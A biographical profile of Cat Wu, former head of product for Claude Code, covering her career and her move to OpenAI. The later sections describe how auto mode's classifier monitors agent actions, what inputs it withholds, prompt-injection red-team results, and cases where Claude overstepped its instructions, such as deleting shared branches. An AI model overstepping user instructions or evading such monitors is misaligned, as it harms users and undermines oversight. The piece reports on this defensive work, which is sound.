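# Cat Wu: Professional Biography of the Former Head of Product for Claude Code

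## Who is Cat Wu, and what did she do before Anthropic?

Cat (Catherine) Wu is a software engineer, product manager and former venture investor. She led product work on Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, until she left in autumn 2026. She now leads product management for the core products of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and Anthropic's main rival.

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits files, runs commands and carries out programming tasks over many steps. It uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The model can only produce text on its own, so the agent's software gives it tools for taking these actions. Suppose a programmer reports that a website's login page rejects valid passwords. The model sends a request to search the project's files for the login code, and the software runs the search and returns the result. The model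 then sends requests to open one of those files, change a line and run the project's tests. If a test fails, the software returns the error message to the model, which tries again until the tests pass or a person needs to decide something. Earlier AI tools for programmers mostly suggested the next few lines of code, or answered questions in a chat window from which the programmer copied code by hand.

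Claude Code, Anthropic's product of this kind, runs on the company's Claude models. Anthropic's staff got access to it in autumn 2024, and the public in February 2025.

A product manager decides with engineers and designers what a product should do, and gets it released. This involves finding out what users struggle with, choosing which features to build first and judging when a feature is good enough to ship. Product managers at most companies write little code and have no formal authority over engineers, whereas an engineering manager runs a team of them. Wu was an engineering manager years before she was a product manager, and none of her known jobs before Anthropic had the title of product manager.

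Two accounts supply nearly all the dates for those jobs. AI Engineer's *Cat Wu*, a speaker biography from a conference for people who build with AI, covers the years from 2018 and still lists Anthropic as her employer. The only source for earlier dates is 王 (2026), *刚刚，Claude Code产品一姐加入OpenAI*, a report on her move to OpenAI for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi. It gives no source for its university dates. The two accounts agree where they overlap, but this is weak corroboration because both may draw on a profile Wu wrote herself. Index Ventures, the investment firm where she worked until 2024, published a biography of Wu and a short interview with her, which confirm her main employers and their order but give no dates.

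### Princeton and Scratchwork

According to 王, Wu studied computer science at Princeton University from 2013 to 2017 and went on exchange to ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university. Index Ventures confirms the degree, a bachelor of science in engineering. The Zhidongxi report is the only source for the exchange, and it doesn't give the dates or length.

Princeton University's *COS 333* (2020), a list of past student projects from a programming course, includes a Catherine Wu who may be her. In spring 2015, this student was in a team of four that built OBO, an iPhone app that let communities set up their own local marketplaces. Cat Wu would have been in the second year of her degree then, but the name is common and nothing else in the entry links it to her.

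王 also reports that as an undergraduate she developed Scratchwork, a shared whiteboard application, with fellow students. Princeton University's *Starting from scratch* (2017) describes the product itself in detail. Scratchwork ran in a web browser and let people in different places draw and write by hand on the same board. Its founders had taught students overseas and worked with advisers on dissertations, and they found the existing tools too limited for either. Unusually, a user could photograph a handwritten page, a chalkboard or a napkin, and the software turned the writing into separate digital objects that the user could move around the board.

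Wu's share of this work is unclear. Princeton University credits three people with the idea: Greg Gauthier and John Stogin, who both finished doctorates in mathematics in 2017, and Mary-Grace Stone, who had graduated in politics the year before. A team of undergraduates and graduate students helped them, but the university names only one of these helpers, who is not Wu. The timing is also slightly off, because the three founders developed Scratchwork in the summer of 2017, during a ten-week university programme for student start-ups, when Wu's undergraduate years were over or nearly so. She may have worked on an earlier version, or Zhidongxi may have counted the summer after graduation as part of her student days. Neither account describes her as a founder, so "contributor" is the safer term.

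### YouTube and Scale AI

After Princeton, Wu spent about a year at YouTube, doing what 王 describes only as technical work. Her title and what she built there are unknown. Index Ventures' biography of her also lists the bank JPMorgan as an early employer. VCDir's *Catherine Wu*, an entry in an investor directory, reproduces what looks like an older version of that biography, which adds the review site Yelp. The JPMorgan and Yelp jobs are undated. If she spent the year after graduation at YouTube, they were most likely student internships, though that is a guess based on the timing.

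She joined Scale AI as a product engineer in 2018 and stayed until 2020. Scale supplied labelled data to companies training AI models. A model that recognises pedestrians, for example, learns from many images in which people have already marked them. This marking is slow, dull work that developers would rather buy than do themselves. *Powering the Future of AI Safely and Ambitiously*, a tribute by Index Ventures, one of Scale's investors, describes data as the bottleneck at the time, because models could not learn without huge amounts of clean, structured data. Scale used software and a large workforce of human labellers to produce it.

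A product engineer normally writes the parts of a program that customers use, but Wu's work at Scale went well beyond that. According to an older text on VCDir, she "grew the labeler community" and worked with important autonomous-vehicle customers, who needed labels in bulk. According to her current Index Ventures biography, she "led operations" and worked with strategic customers. These may well be the same duties under a grander name. The older wording is more useful because it specifies that she managed the supply of people who did the labelling.

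Wu's own recollection fits either version. She told Index Ventures that at Scale she found code to be a powerful way to solve operational problems and also worked with the marketing, sales and recruiting staff. She concluded that a company needs more than a technical advantage over its competitors. Later, as an investor, she looked for founders who could handle both the technical and commercial sides.

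### Dagster Labs, then called Elementl

Wu next worked at Elementl, which made the Dagster software and was later renamed Dagster Labs. Most biographies use the later name, but Dagster's *privacy policy* (2021), which took effect on 14 July of that year, calls the company Elementl. AI Engineer lists Wu as an engineering manager there in 2020 and 2021.

Nick Schrock, a former Facebook engineer and co-creator of GraphQL, a widely used programming technology, founded the company. In *Why Elementl and Dagster*, he argued that businesses had largely solved the problem of storing and processing large amounts of data, but were now struggling with the tangle of programs that handled it. A retailer's sales forecast, for example, may depend on a dozen programs, each of which needs the output of another. Dagster, a data orchestrator, starts such programs in the right order, tracks what each one produced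 and helps engineers find the fault when something breaks. It was open source, so anyone could run it for free, and the company still needed something to sell.

According to AI Engineer, Wu led the work on Elementl's first commercial product from the initial idea to its first use by alpha users, the earliest testers. Index Ventures identifies the product as Dagster Cloud.

Dagster Cloud was a hosted version of the orchestrator for companies that did not want to maintain it themselves. Schrock explained in *Introducing Dagster Cloud* that Elementl ran the "control plane", the part that schedules work and records and displays the results, while the customer's code and data stayed on the customer's side. A small program there checked Dagster Cloud at intervals for work that was due, started it and sent back logs. Schrock calls this program an "agent", an older use of the word, unrelated to AI.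 Dagster Cloud did not need to open a connection into the customer's systems, which matters to companies whose security teams would refuse one.

Much of the rest of the product was meant to make programmers' daily work less tedious. Elementl could update its side of the service without breaking what customers had written. It was also building a feature that would attach a working preview to any proposed change to a data pipeline, so that an engineer's colleagues could inspect the result as well as the code. Dagster Cloud is the closest of Wu's earlier projects to her later work on Claude Code, because it was a commercial tool for programmers and she was involved from the idea to the first users.

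Wu had left and become an investor by the time Dagster Cloud reached general release in 2022. The claim that she "led the development" of the product therefore holds for its first stage, and other people finished it. Schrock's launch post does not mention her, but it is written in the company's voice and credits no individual engineers, so the only evidence for her role is in the biographies.

### Index Ventures

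Wu worked at the venture capital firm Index Ventures from October 2021 to August 2024. Index raises money from large investors and buys shares in young companies, hoping that a few will grow enough to make up for the many that do not. Its investments have included the workplace chat service Slack, the financial app Revolut and the French AI company Mistral. Prakash (2024) reported in *The European VC wunderkind behind Mistral, Revolut and Slack* that the firm raised another $2.3 billion in July 2024, a month before Wu left.

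Index was an investor in both of her previous employers. It had backed Scale, and Mike Volpi of Index led Elementl's $14 million Series A, an early round of venture funding, according to Schrock. Neither Schrock nor Index connects these investments with her hiring, though she may have come to the firm's notice through them.

The sources conflict over her title. AI Engineer and 王 both describe her as a partner, while Zonebourse's *Catherine Wu*, an entry in a French-language financial directory, lists her as "Corporate Officer/Principal". At many venture firms, a principal ranks below a partner and has less say over which investments go ahead. Index Ventures gives no rank in its biography. The Zonebourse label reads like a standard category that the directory applies to thousands of people, so it is weak evidence against "partner". The evidence for "partner" is also weak if it comes from Wu's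 own profile. A promotion during her time there would explain the conflict.

Accounts of how long she worked in venture capital don't quite match. Lenny's Newsletter's *How Anthropic’s product team moves faster than anyone else*, the introduction to a podcast interview from April 2026, says she spent years as an engineer and then worked "briefly" in venture capital. The conference biography's dates put her at Index for two years and ten months, probably longer than she had stayed in any earlier job.

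Her interests as an investor shifted during that time. Her VCDir biography, which is probably the earlier one because it still uses the name Elementl, lists a focus on business software, particularly data infrastructure, developer tools and AI. The later biography, from Index Ventures, adds consumer products, and its list of special interests replaces developer tools with "vertical software" (programs for a single industry) and applications that use AI.

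In the accompanying interview with Index Ventures, she still seemed interested in developer tools. She said she favoured ones that solved a large problem, that a team could adopt a piece at a time and that programmers would enjoy using. In AI, she said she followed the research to learn what the latest models could do, then worked out which industries and jobs stood to gain. Much as a product manager might, she advised founders to find every customer's top two problems and solve those first, which would earn them the right to expand into neighbouring areas. She also advised them to protect time for planning larger product bets, because daily operations would otherwise take it up.

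Her investments are mostly unknown. Her Index Ventures biography names none. VCDir lists one, the machine-learning start-up DynamoFL, but a directory entry like this is weak evidence that she led the deal.

Wu kept programming as an investor, and AI Engineer describes two tools she built to find start-ups. One scanned the social network X for announcements of new companies, and the other detected open-source projects that were gaining momentum. Both could help an early-stage investor reach founders before competitors did. Rival firms have usually called a start-up's founders by the time the press writes about it, but a post on X may appear the day they begin. An open-source project gathers users publicly, sometimes well before the people behind it are looking for money. Wu had seen this from the inside with Dagster, which grew publicly while the company behind it kept quiet. It is not known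 how her software measured momentum or whether Index ever made an investment because of it. She left the firm for Anthropic in August 2024.

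## How did she come to lead product for Claude Code?

Wu joined Anthropic in August 2024 as a product manager on the research side, according to TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮*, a Chinese report on her later move to OpenAI. The report does not describe her tasks, but such a job at an AI company usually means finding out what customers want the models to do better, telling the people who train them, and working out what a new ability is good for. The job put Wu close to Anthropic's researchers, who were among the first regular users of what became Claude Code.

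Nearly everything known about this period comes from people who worked on the tool. Wu and the tool's creator, the engineer Boris Cherny, gave their account in Latent Space's 2025 podcast interview *Claude Code*. Anthropic published an oral history, *The Making of Claude Code*, in July 2026. 凤凰网's *亲历者讲述：Claude Code是怎样炼成的？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, retells it at length. The publication Zimubang (字母榜) wrote both this article and the TMTPost report, so it means little when the two agree on a detail.

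### Coding tools at Anthropic before Claude Code

Anthropic had been working towards a coding agent since well before Wu or Cherny arrived. According to 凤凰网, the researcher Dawn Drain began teaching Claude to program in 2021, starting with small functions that often failed their tests. The company's first product attempt, in 2022, was an assistant inside a code editor that offered several answers to a programmer's question but could not search files or run anything. By 2023 researchers had connected models to a command line, so the models could run their own code and see the results. Drain was meanwhile trying to get Claude to write a "diff", an exact list of the lines to delete from and add to an existing file, which she later said took her an embarrassingly long time.

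This work led to clide, an internal tool that was slow to start and needed long, arcane commands. Drain once used it to answer a question about a folder with too much text for one model to take in. The tool sent the job to a hundred copies of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model, and collected their answers. Cherny first saw its worth after he had written a small change by hand and a colleague, Adam Wolff, told him to try clide on it. He pasted in a description of the problem, and clide produced the complete change, which was five to ten lines long.

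### Cherny's prototype

*How Claude Code is built* (2025), a newsletter article based on interviews with the team, also reports that Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024. He went to Labs, an experimental team that co-founder Ben Mann had started that January because nobody was yet selling a coding agent that could do real work. Cherny wanted to begin with a small tool for checking code, but Mann told him to attempt something much bigger. To learn how Anthropic's programming interface worked, Cherny built a series of prototypes, including Claude CLI, which took him about two days.

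Claude CLI (short for "command-line interface") ran in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Its first uses were odd. For example, it took a screenshot of Apple Music to work out what Cherny was listening to. He told Latent Space that he began using it every day only after he gave it access to the terminal and the ability to write code.

When Cherny posted a demonstration of the tool on Anthropic's Slack, it got two or three likes. The next day he saw a colleague, Robert Boyce, using the tool to write code at the office. Cherny later gave it to his core team and then to all of Anthropic's engineers and researchers, and for days the chart of daily users was, in his word, "vertical". In Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026), Cherny recalls the chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking whether he was forcing engineers to use it. The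 staff's indifference was brief, and may have been to the demonstration more than to the tool.

### Wu as a user

Wu was one of the most active early testers, according to TMTPost. She told Latent Space that she was analysing a lot of data at the time and used the tool to build visualisations. She could easily set up a small web page showing all the summary statistics at once, and she sent Cherny a number of these.

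Her more ambitious project was a reinforcement-learning environment, a set of automatically scored tasks that a model learns from by trial and error. A simple one for programming might contain hundreds of small projects, each with a bug that makes a test fail. The model tries to fix the bug, the software runs the test, and the model earns a reward if the test passes. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what earned rewards. Building such an environment usually takes a lot of code to set up each project, run the model's attempt in isolation, and compute a score that the model cannot earn by cheating.

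TMTPost reports that Wu gave Claude CLI instructions for tens of hours until the job was done, without writing any code herself, and that this got her hooked. It doesn't explain what the environment was for or whether Anthropic ever trained a model in it. It also gives no source for the story, which presumably came from Wu.

The work took tens of hours, even with an agent doing it, because the models of the time needed a lot of steering. Hiller (2026), in *Anthropic PM Reveals How AI Tools Are Reshaping Product Development Cycles*, repeats figures that Wu later cited from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. The updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet of autumn 2024 could handle software tasks that take a person 21 minutes, and by early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks that take a person nearly 12 hours. These figures are generous, because METR only requires a model to succeed about half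 the time. With a 2024 model, Wu would have had to break the work into many small pieces and check each one.

In the oral history, as TMTPost retells it, Wu recalls sending Cherny very long messages of feedback. He replied quickly, often to say that he had already built the feature she wanted or fixed the bug.

### The invitation

Wu said in the Latent Space interview that Cherny asked her at some point whether she wanted to work on the tool. Cherny added that the team was looking for a product manager and considering a few people, and that he told the manager he wanted Wu. He mentioned her feedback when he said this, so it probably mattered more than her earlier career, although her work on Dagster Cloud may also have helped.

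The Claude Code team had few openings. According to 凤凰网, Cherny asked the head of engineering at Labs every week that autumn for more engineers, but Wolff, the team's first manager, wanted to keep it small. Wolff feared that a larger group would over-design the product and spend its time in meetings. Cherny later conceded that the small team had helped.

At first only Cherny, Sid Bidasaria and, for a short time, Mann worked on the project. Wu named the same three to Latent Space as the original team. She is therefore not one of the tool's creators, although *How Claude Code is built* correctly calls her its "founding product manager". Neither she nor Cherny has said exactly when the invitation came, but it was after the tool had spread among Anthropic's researchers and, if TMTPost has the order of events right, before the public release.

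### The release in February 2025

Anthropic approved the project in December 2024. According to 凤凰网, people from Labs and other teams then joined for a final two-week push, which brought the group to six or seven. They added what a public product needs, such as a login process and a way to report problems. Code review was light, and Cherny had built automatic updates early on, so someone who reported a bug might have a fix within minutes.

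People inside Anthropic were enthusiastic about the tool, but an early trial before its release went less well. Wu recalled that many testers thought the idea was cool but found a lot of bugs. The team released it anyway in February 2025 under a new name, Claude Code, which came from Alex Isken in product marketing. It was a research preview, an early public release that the company labels unfinished so that users' reactions can shape it. Both Chinese retellings say the team decided to go ahead, and neither credits the decision to Wu in particular.

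The decision relied on models that did not exist yet. According to 凤凰网, Mann advised building products of this kind when they work only 20 or 30 per cent of the time, because the next model might bring that to 80 per cent and the one after it to more than 90. Cherny made a similar argument to Latent Space. He said the team would have built something like Cursor, a popular code editor with AI features, if it had wanted broad appeal straight away. Instead, it chose a simpler tool that might become a big product a year or so later, as the models improved. The risk was that people who saw the early version fail would not come back.

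Some users took to Claude Code early. Austin Ray, an engineer at the financial technology company Ramp, felt within five minutes that the tool would change everything, and went from desk to desk getting colleagues to install it. He later held weekly feedback sessions with Wu and Cherny, which are among the few specific details known about her work in these months. Jarred Sumner, the founder of the programming tool Bun, asked Claude Code to add a compression feature. Its first attempts were poor, but it succeeded after several rounds of correction, and he changed Bun's priorities to make the project easier for Claude Code to work on.

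Others, even at Anthropic, found the early tool less useful. Tristan Hume, a performance engineer there, worked on code for specialised chips, some of it without public documentation. The tool could do only a small part of that work.

Anthropic opened Claude Code for general use in May 2025, the same month it released the Claude 4 models. 凤凰网 treats those models as the turning point, and argues that product design could achieve only so much until the models were good enough. That seems right, and it limits how much of the later growth anyone can credit to Wu or Cherny. When the better models arrived, their team already had a working product and users reporting its faults.

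### From product manager to head of product

Latent Space introduced Wu in 2025 as the "PM" (product manager) for Claude Code and Cherny as its lead engineer. *How Claude Code is built* called her the "founding product manager" that September. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI tools, called her "Claude Code PM" on 15 October, three months after she and Cherny had briefly left for Cursor and returned.

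The title "Head of Product for Claude Code" appears by 19 March 2026 in Hiller's summary of Wu's essay *Product management on the AI exponential*. The Human2AI's *Anthropic* (2026), which also summarizes the essay, gives her the same title, so both summaries probably copied it from the essay.

There is little evidence that Wu was promoted between October and March, although a promotion would explain the change in title. "PM" is also a common name for the occupation at any rank. Hiller calls Wu an "Anthropic PM" in the headline and head of product in the first sentence below it, so she could already have had the higher title in October. 凤凰网 describes her as the person in charge of product in its account of the February 2025 release. That is weak evidence that she had the role earlier, because the article appeared in July 2026 and may use the title she had by then.

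Her role also expanded beyond programming. In January 2026, Anthropic launched Cowork, its agent for office and other non-programming tasks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*). By April, Lenny's Newsletter was introducing Wu as head of product for both Claude Code and Cowork. TMTPost adds that she contributed to Claude Tag, Anthropic's shared agent in Slack, but gives her no separate title for that work.

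The "head of Claude Code" in Nolan's headline is Cherny. Wu was head of product only, but the two titles are easy to confuse, particularly in short news items about her departure.

### How large the product became

According to TMTPost, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, a year after Claude Code's release, that the product's annualised revenue had passed $2.5 billion and that its weekly active users had doubled since the start of the year. Annualised revenue scales up income from a recent short period to a full year, so Claude Code was bringing in a little over $200 million a month and had not yet earned $2.5 billion.

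TMTPost reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's autumn 2026 stock market listing contains no newer revenue figure for Claude Code, but indicates what heavy users spend. In the third quarter of 2026, people on Claude Enterprise, the company's plan for large organisations, spent less than $75 a month on average if they did not use Claude Code. Among those who did, the top 5 per cent of spenders averaged about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month.

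This comparison makes Claude Code look better than it should, because it sets the heaviest spenders in one group against the average of the other. In 2025, Wu told Latent Space that Claude Code cost about $6 a day per active user, which comes to roughly $130 over a month of working days. That figure is more useful for ordinary users, though it is now old.

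## What did she do as head of product, and what has she said about trusting agents?

Wu and Cherny ran this growing product together. According to a summary of her April 2026 interview with Lenny's Newsletter, Cherny, as technical lead, set out what Claude Code should be in three to six months. Wu planned how to get there, coordinated the other teams needed for a release and resolved whatever was delaying it. She said they agreed on about 80 per cent of things, and when they disagreed, whoever cared more about the question decided.

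In June 2026, Lenny's Newsletter's *Building the most AI-pilled engineering team in the world* introduced Fiona Fung as the manager of the Claude Code and Cowork teams, overseeing Cherny and all the engineers and product managers. That would include Wu, who led product decisions, though the introduction does not name her. Anthropic calls Fung director of engineering in *Running an AI-native engineering org*, an article about a talk she gave in San Francisco, but leader for engineering and product in its programme for a Tokyo event.

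### Short experiments and early releases

Wu said the time many features took had fallen from six months to one month, and sometimes to a day. Long planning makes little sense at that pace, so team members built rough working versions and let colleagues try them. AI Engineer lists Claude Code's desktop version, its to-do lists and the tool it uses to ask users questions among the features that began this way. The engineer Thariq Shihipar introduced the question tool. Wu contributed the method in such cases, but the ideas often came from other people.

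She described the next step in a public conversation with Shihipar in July 2026, and Willison (2026) published the edited transcript in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. A new feature went first to Anthropic's staff and some early customers. Anthropic released it to the public only after it had reached a set number of active users and kept enough of them. Wu did not give either threshold.

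Wu sometimes let users' habits outweigh her own preferences. She saw little need for Remote Control, which connects a phone or web browser to a Claude Code session on the user's computer, because she ran her simple tasks in the cloud. After people told her that they plugged in their laptops every night and directed several sessions from the couch, the team put more work into the feature.

Most features came out as research previews. Wu told Lenny's Newsletter that the label made clear a feature might not last, which made it easier to release something unfinished. The team also kept a permanent "launch room", where documentation, marketing and developer relations staff could prepare an announcement by the next day. She still wanted written specifications for vague ideas and for projects that needed a lot of infrastructure.

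A product built on fast-changing models also ends up with parts it no longer needs. According to *Cat Wu on AI Product*, a set of notes on the April interview, early models that had to change twenty places in a program might stop after five. To get the model to finish, the team gave Claude Code a to-do list and regular reminders to update it. Later models completed every item without the reminders, and the team removed them. At every model launch, the team also reread the whole system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, to find more to delete.

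By July, Shihipar said, the system prompt for the newest models was 80 per cent shorter. Wu said the team had softened an instruction to test every change to a program's interface, because such testing makes sense for a redesign but is wasteful when the user wants one phrase corrected. Older models kept the full version.

Releasing features this quickly could also let mistakes through. The April interview covered one such mistake, the leak of Claude Code's source code. Wu called it human error, explaining that someone had written a change with Claude's help and two layers of human review had missed the problem. Anthropic tightened its process afterwards and kept the engineer. As reported, her answer was more about blame than speed, and it left open whether a slower release would have caught the mistake.

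Some users had a more practical complaint, that agents working more independently used up their allowance faster. *Cat Wu (@_catwu)*, an anonymous survey of her posts on X up to April 2026, quotes one who had used half a session's allowance in five minutes. It says she replied to such users with advice about plans and pricing and avoided the underlying criticism. That is a harsh reading of such short replies.

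### The Excalidraw test

According to AI Engineer, from October 2024 Wu tested what successive Claude models could do by asking each to add a table tool to Excalidraw, an open-source drawing program that runs in a web browser. The task is harder than it sounds because the agent has to find its way around a large existing program and make the new tool work with features such as selecting, resizing and saving.

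Each model got further than the one before but still failed, until Opus 4, released in May 2025, occasionally succeeded. By Opus 4.6, in early 2026, the team was confident enough to try the task live in front of professional developers.

This is a weak measurement because it covers a single task, Wu has given no success rates, and a team's confidence before a demonstration is hard to compare with anything. It was more useful for planning, because it showed her that a feature could be impossible when a project started and feasible before it ended. According to Hiller's summary, that was also the main argument of Wu's March 2026 essay on product management.

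The test also explains why she had the team build prototypes that did not work yet. Automated code review, in which Claude looks for faults in a proposed change, failed several times before Opus 4.5 and 4.6 made it reliable enough to release.

### Cowork and Claude Tag

Anthropic developed Cowork after watching what people did with Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reported that users with no programming background had used Claude Code to book theatre tickets, file taxes and monitor tomato plants. In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork for them, essentially an easier version of the same agent that managed files. Wu recommended it for any work that did not end in code, such as making slides, preparing customer briefings and dealing with a crowded inbox.

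In March, Wu described a routine of using chat for thinking, Claude Code for code and Cowork for everything else. Users disliked having to choose between the products and carry information from one to another. Anthropic merged chat and Cowork on 16 September, as it announced in *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*.

Claude Tag, launched shortly before the July conversation, put the agent into a team's Slack channels. Wu said she might ask it for a first version of a feature and a recording of the result, then bring in a designer to adjust it and an engineer to finish it, all in one thread. Claude Tag also stored a channel's preferences, such as investigating outages and ignoring warnings.

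She said that the internal version of Claude Tag now produced 65 per cent of her product engineering team's pull requests, or proposed code changes. She also said that Claude Code was still better for the most complex tasks, while Claude Tag handled things like routine bug reports, so Claude Tag's share of the work was probably lower than 65 per cent.

It is unclear how much she contributed to either product. Now Finance's *Anthropic Claude Code一姐離職 過檔OpenAI* says only that she took part in developing Claude Code, Cowork and Tag.

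### From permission prompts to auto mode

In 2025 Wu stressed the programmer's control over the agent. In her Latent Space interview, quoted in *Lessons from Cat Wu*, she said that developers should be able to set which actions the agent may take and that they remain responsible for the quality of the code they accept. She later recalled that when Claude Code was new, she read every permission prompt extremely carefully and often refused.

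By July 2026 she was recommending auto mode and said almost everyone at Anthropic used it. Staff got it in January and the public on 24 March. She also used its purpose as her example of a well-defined goal: professional developers were tired of permission prompts, so the team should get them to zero prompts safely.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by John Hughes, explains how auto mode works. Actions that can do little lasting harm, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, go ahead without a check. A second model, the classifier, checks most other actions, including commands and requests to websites. It first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. If it decides to block, it reasons through the same material more carefully before making the final decision.

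The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so they cannot lead it to a bad decision. It also does not receive the files and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker may have hidden instructions (prompt injection). A separate scanner looks for such instructions and warns the agent.

Suppose a user asks the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of the code, and the agent tries to delete some from the shared server. The classifier should block this, because the deletion can't be undone and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The agent then looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to step in.

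### How much risk remains

Wu told Willison that hired testers had tried to trick Claude Code into harmful actions, and that the team had "mitigated every single issue that they found". Willison called that a big claim. Wu answered that the team would publish its evaluations and that auto mode did not catch everything. She said the risk from the main dangers, such as prompt injection and data theft, was far lower than with an average human reviewer. Shihipar went further, saying that auto mode had to be "basically flawless" for agents to run safely for long periods. Hughes had written that auto mode could be valuable without being flawless.

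Anthropic published the figures in August in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Conner Phillippi wrote the post and thanked Wu in it, but did not list her as a contributor. The company had hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts.

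This supports Wu's comparison with an average reviewer, though the testers had nothing of their own to lose. It is better evidence than Anthropic's often-cited figure that users approve 97 per cent of prompts, because most commands are harmless and even a careful reader would approve nearly all of them.

The outside firm Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all such attacks even without auto mode's help, with only 0.09 per cent succeeding when permission checks were switched off.

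Her remark about mitigating every issue is less well supported. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks. After Anthropic used some of them to strengthen auto mode, the share that got through fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Wu may have had other tests in mind, but some attacks still succeeded in this one. In Hughes's earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped its instructions, the classifier missed 17 per cent, or about nine. In those cases, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

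Yossi Pik (2026), writing for the security company Backslash, accepts that one model guarding another is better than a tired human, but objects that a model's judgement is probabilistic and security also needs fixed rules. Claude Code has some fixed rules, because most permission rules that a user or company sets apply before the classifier does. Anthropic has also added "hard denies", which are actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. These only partly meet Pik's objection, because the classifier still has to recognise such an action.

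Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode still carries risk. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the mode in isolated environments, where a mistake can do less damage. The August post still advises people to check Claude's actions manually when making high-stakes changes to live systems. Hughes concedes that auto mode is arguably a step back for anyone who actually reads every prompt. It nevertheless became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, although users could switch it off.

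### Checking code and behaviour

Auto mode governs what an agent does while it works, but someone or something still has to check the large amount of code it produces. Anthropic says its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’* that Cherny had not written a line by hand in eight months.

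Wu told Willison that the team was working towards "a world where humans don't need to be in the loop", but code owners, the people responsible for particular parts of the program, still had to review the most critical changes to the core of Claude Code manually. Shihipar gave the system prompt as an example of a part with an owner, and said that an automated reviewer also examined every change.

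The automated reviewer could approve changes to the outer parts of the product on its own. Wu said it had taken more than six months to reach this point. People reviewed everything at first, and stopped only for files where the automated reviewer was catching all the problems. When a change later caused an incident, the team added it to an evaluation so that future versions of the reviewer had to catch it. This is a sensible way to hand over work gradually, but it can only test the reviewer against faults that someone has noticed.

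Wu also wanted evaluations of behaviour. The basic ones measure ability by checking whether Claude can fix the bugs and pass the tests when given the code and a full description of the task. An agent can do well on these and still annoy its users. Her examples were Claude telling people it was time to go to sleep, and stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. The team ranked such complaints and wrote evaluations for them one by one, though she said coverage was incomplete. The tests for dangerous behaviour that she mentioned were mainly for auto mode.

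### Agents that act before anyone asks

Wu told TechCrunch in May 2026 that the next big step was "proactivity". NDTV's *In The Future, AI Will Anticipate Your Needs Before You Know Them* quotes her as expecting Claude to understand what a person works on and set up some automations for them. She made a similar prediction in 2025.

Claude Tag did part of this by July. Someone could tell it to watch a channel for bug reports, and it would keep proposing fixes without being asked again. A person still had to decide what to automate, whereas Wu predicted that Claude would decide. The Human2AI's *TechCrunch* (2026), a summary of the interview, argues that such products raise questions about consent and about how users can understand and reverse what the agent did. It does not attribute these points to Wu.

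On 22 October Anthropic launched Claude Duet. *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals* (Dotson, 2026) describes it in the terms Wu had used. It is unknown whether Wu worked on it.

In the same interview she said that people would still need expert knowledge to supervise agents and recognize their mistakes. She hoped AI would take over tedious tasks and leave people more time for creative work. Two months later she said she wanted to take humans out of the loop, which is somewhat at odds with the need for expert supervision, although she was talking about code review at Anthropic.

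### Anthropic's mission

Wu has spoken of the company's safety mission mainly as a way to settle arguments. In the April interview, she said that when two priorities compete, staff ask which better serves the goal of safe and widely beneficial AI, and then everyone supports the answer, even those whose product loses out. *Cat Wu on AI Product* quotes her as saying, "If Claude Code failed but Anthropic succeeded, I would be extremely happy."

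A shared goal may well reduce rivalry between teams, but people who agree on a mission can still disagree about which choice serves it. Wu also gave plainly commercial reasons for Anthropic's restrictions on using its subscriptions with OpenClaw, a personal AI agent from outside the company. She said that computing power was too scarce to subsidise such use, that Anthropic's own products and API came first, and that businesses were trying to be profitable.

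In February 2026 she also wrote on X that she was proud to work at Anthropic and stand up for its values, in support of a statement by Amodei on the company's dealings with the US Department of War. It was her most popular post in the period that *Cat Wu (@_catwu)* covers, but it did not set out a policy of her own. Her other public remarks on risk mostly concern what an agent might do to a user's code or data. She has no known published position on AI regulation or on larger dangers such as people losing control of advanced AI.

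## When did she leave Anthropic, and what does she do now?

Wu has left Anthropic twice. In July 2025 she and Cherny went to Cursor, then returned about two weeks later. She left again on 30 October 2026 and announced on 4 November that she was joining OpenAI.

### Two weeks at Cursor

The technology publication The Information reported that Anysphere, the start-up that makes the AI code editor Cursor, had hired Wu and Cherny. Investing.com's *Anysphere hires Anthropic’s Claude Code leaders amid AI talent race* (2025) summarised the report on 1 July. Cherny started that week as chief architect and head of engineering, and Wu became head of product.

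This was awkward for Anthropic, because Anysphere was both a customer and a competitor. Cursor ran on Anthropic's models, and Investing.com ranks it among Anthropic's largest customers when the company's revenue was running at $4 billion a year. Anthropic had also been selling its own coding tool since February. A newsletter from The Information called the two recruits "the two leaders" of Cursor's rival. Cherny said they would work on agent-like features for coding tasks with many steps, similar to what they had been building at Anthropic.

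Wu's job at Cursor was, by title, more senior than her post as product manager at Anthropic. There is no sign that Anthropic matched the Cursor title to get her back.

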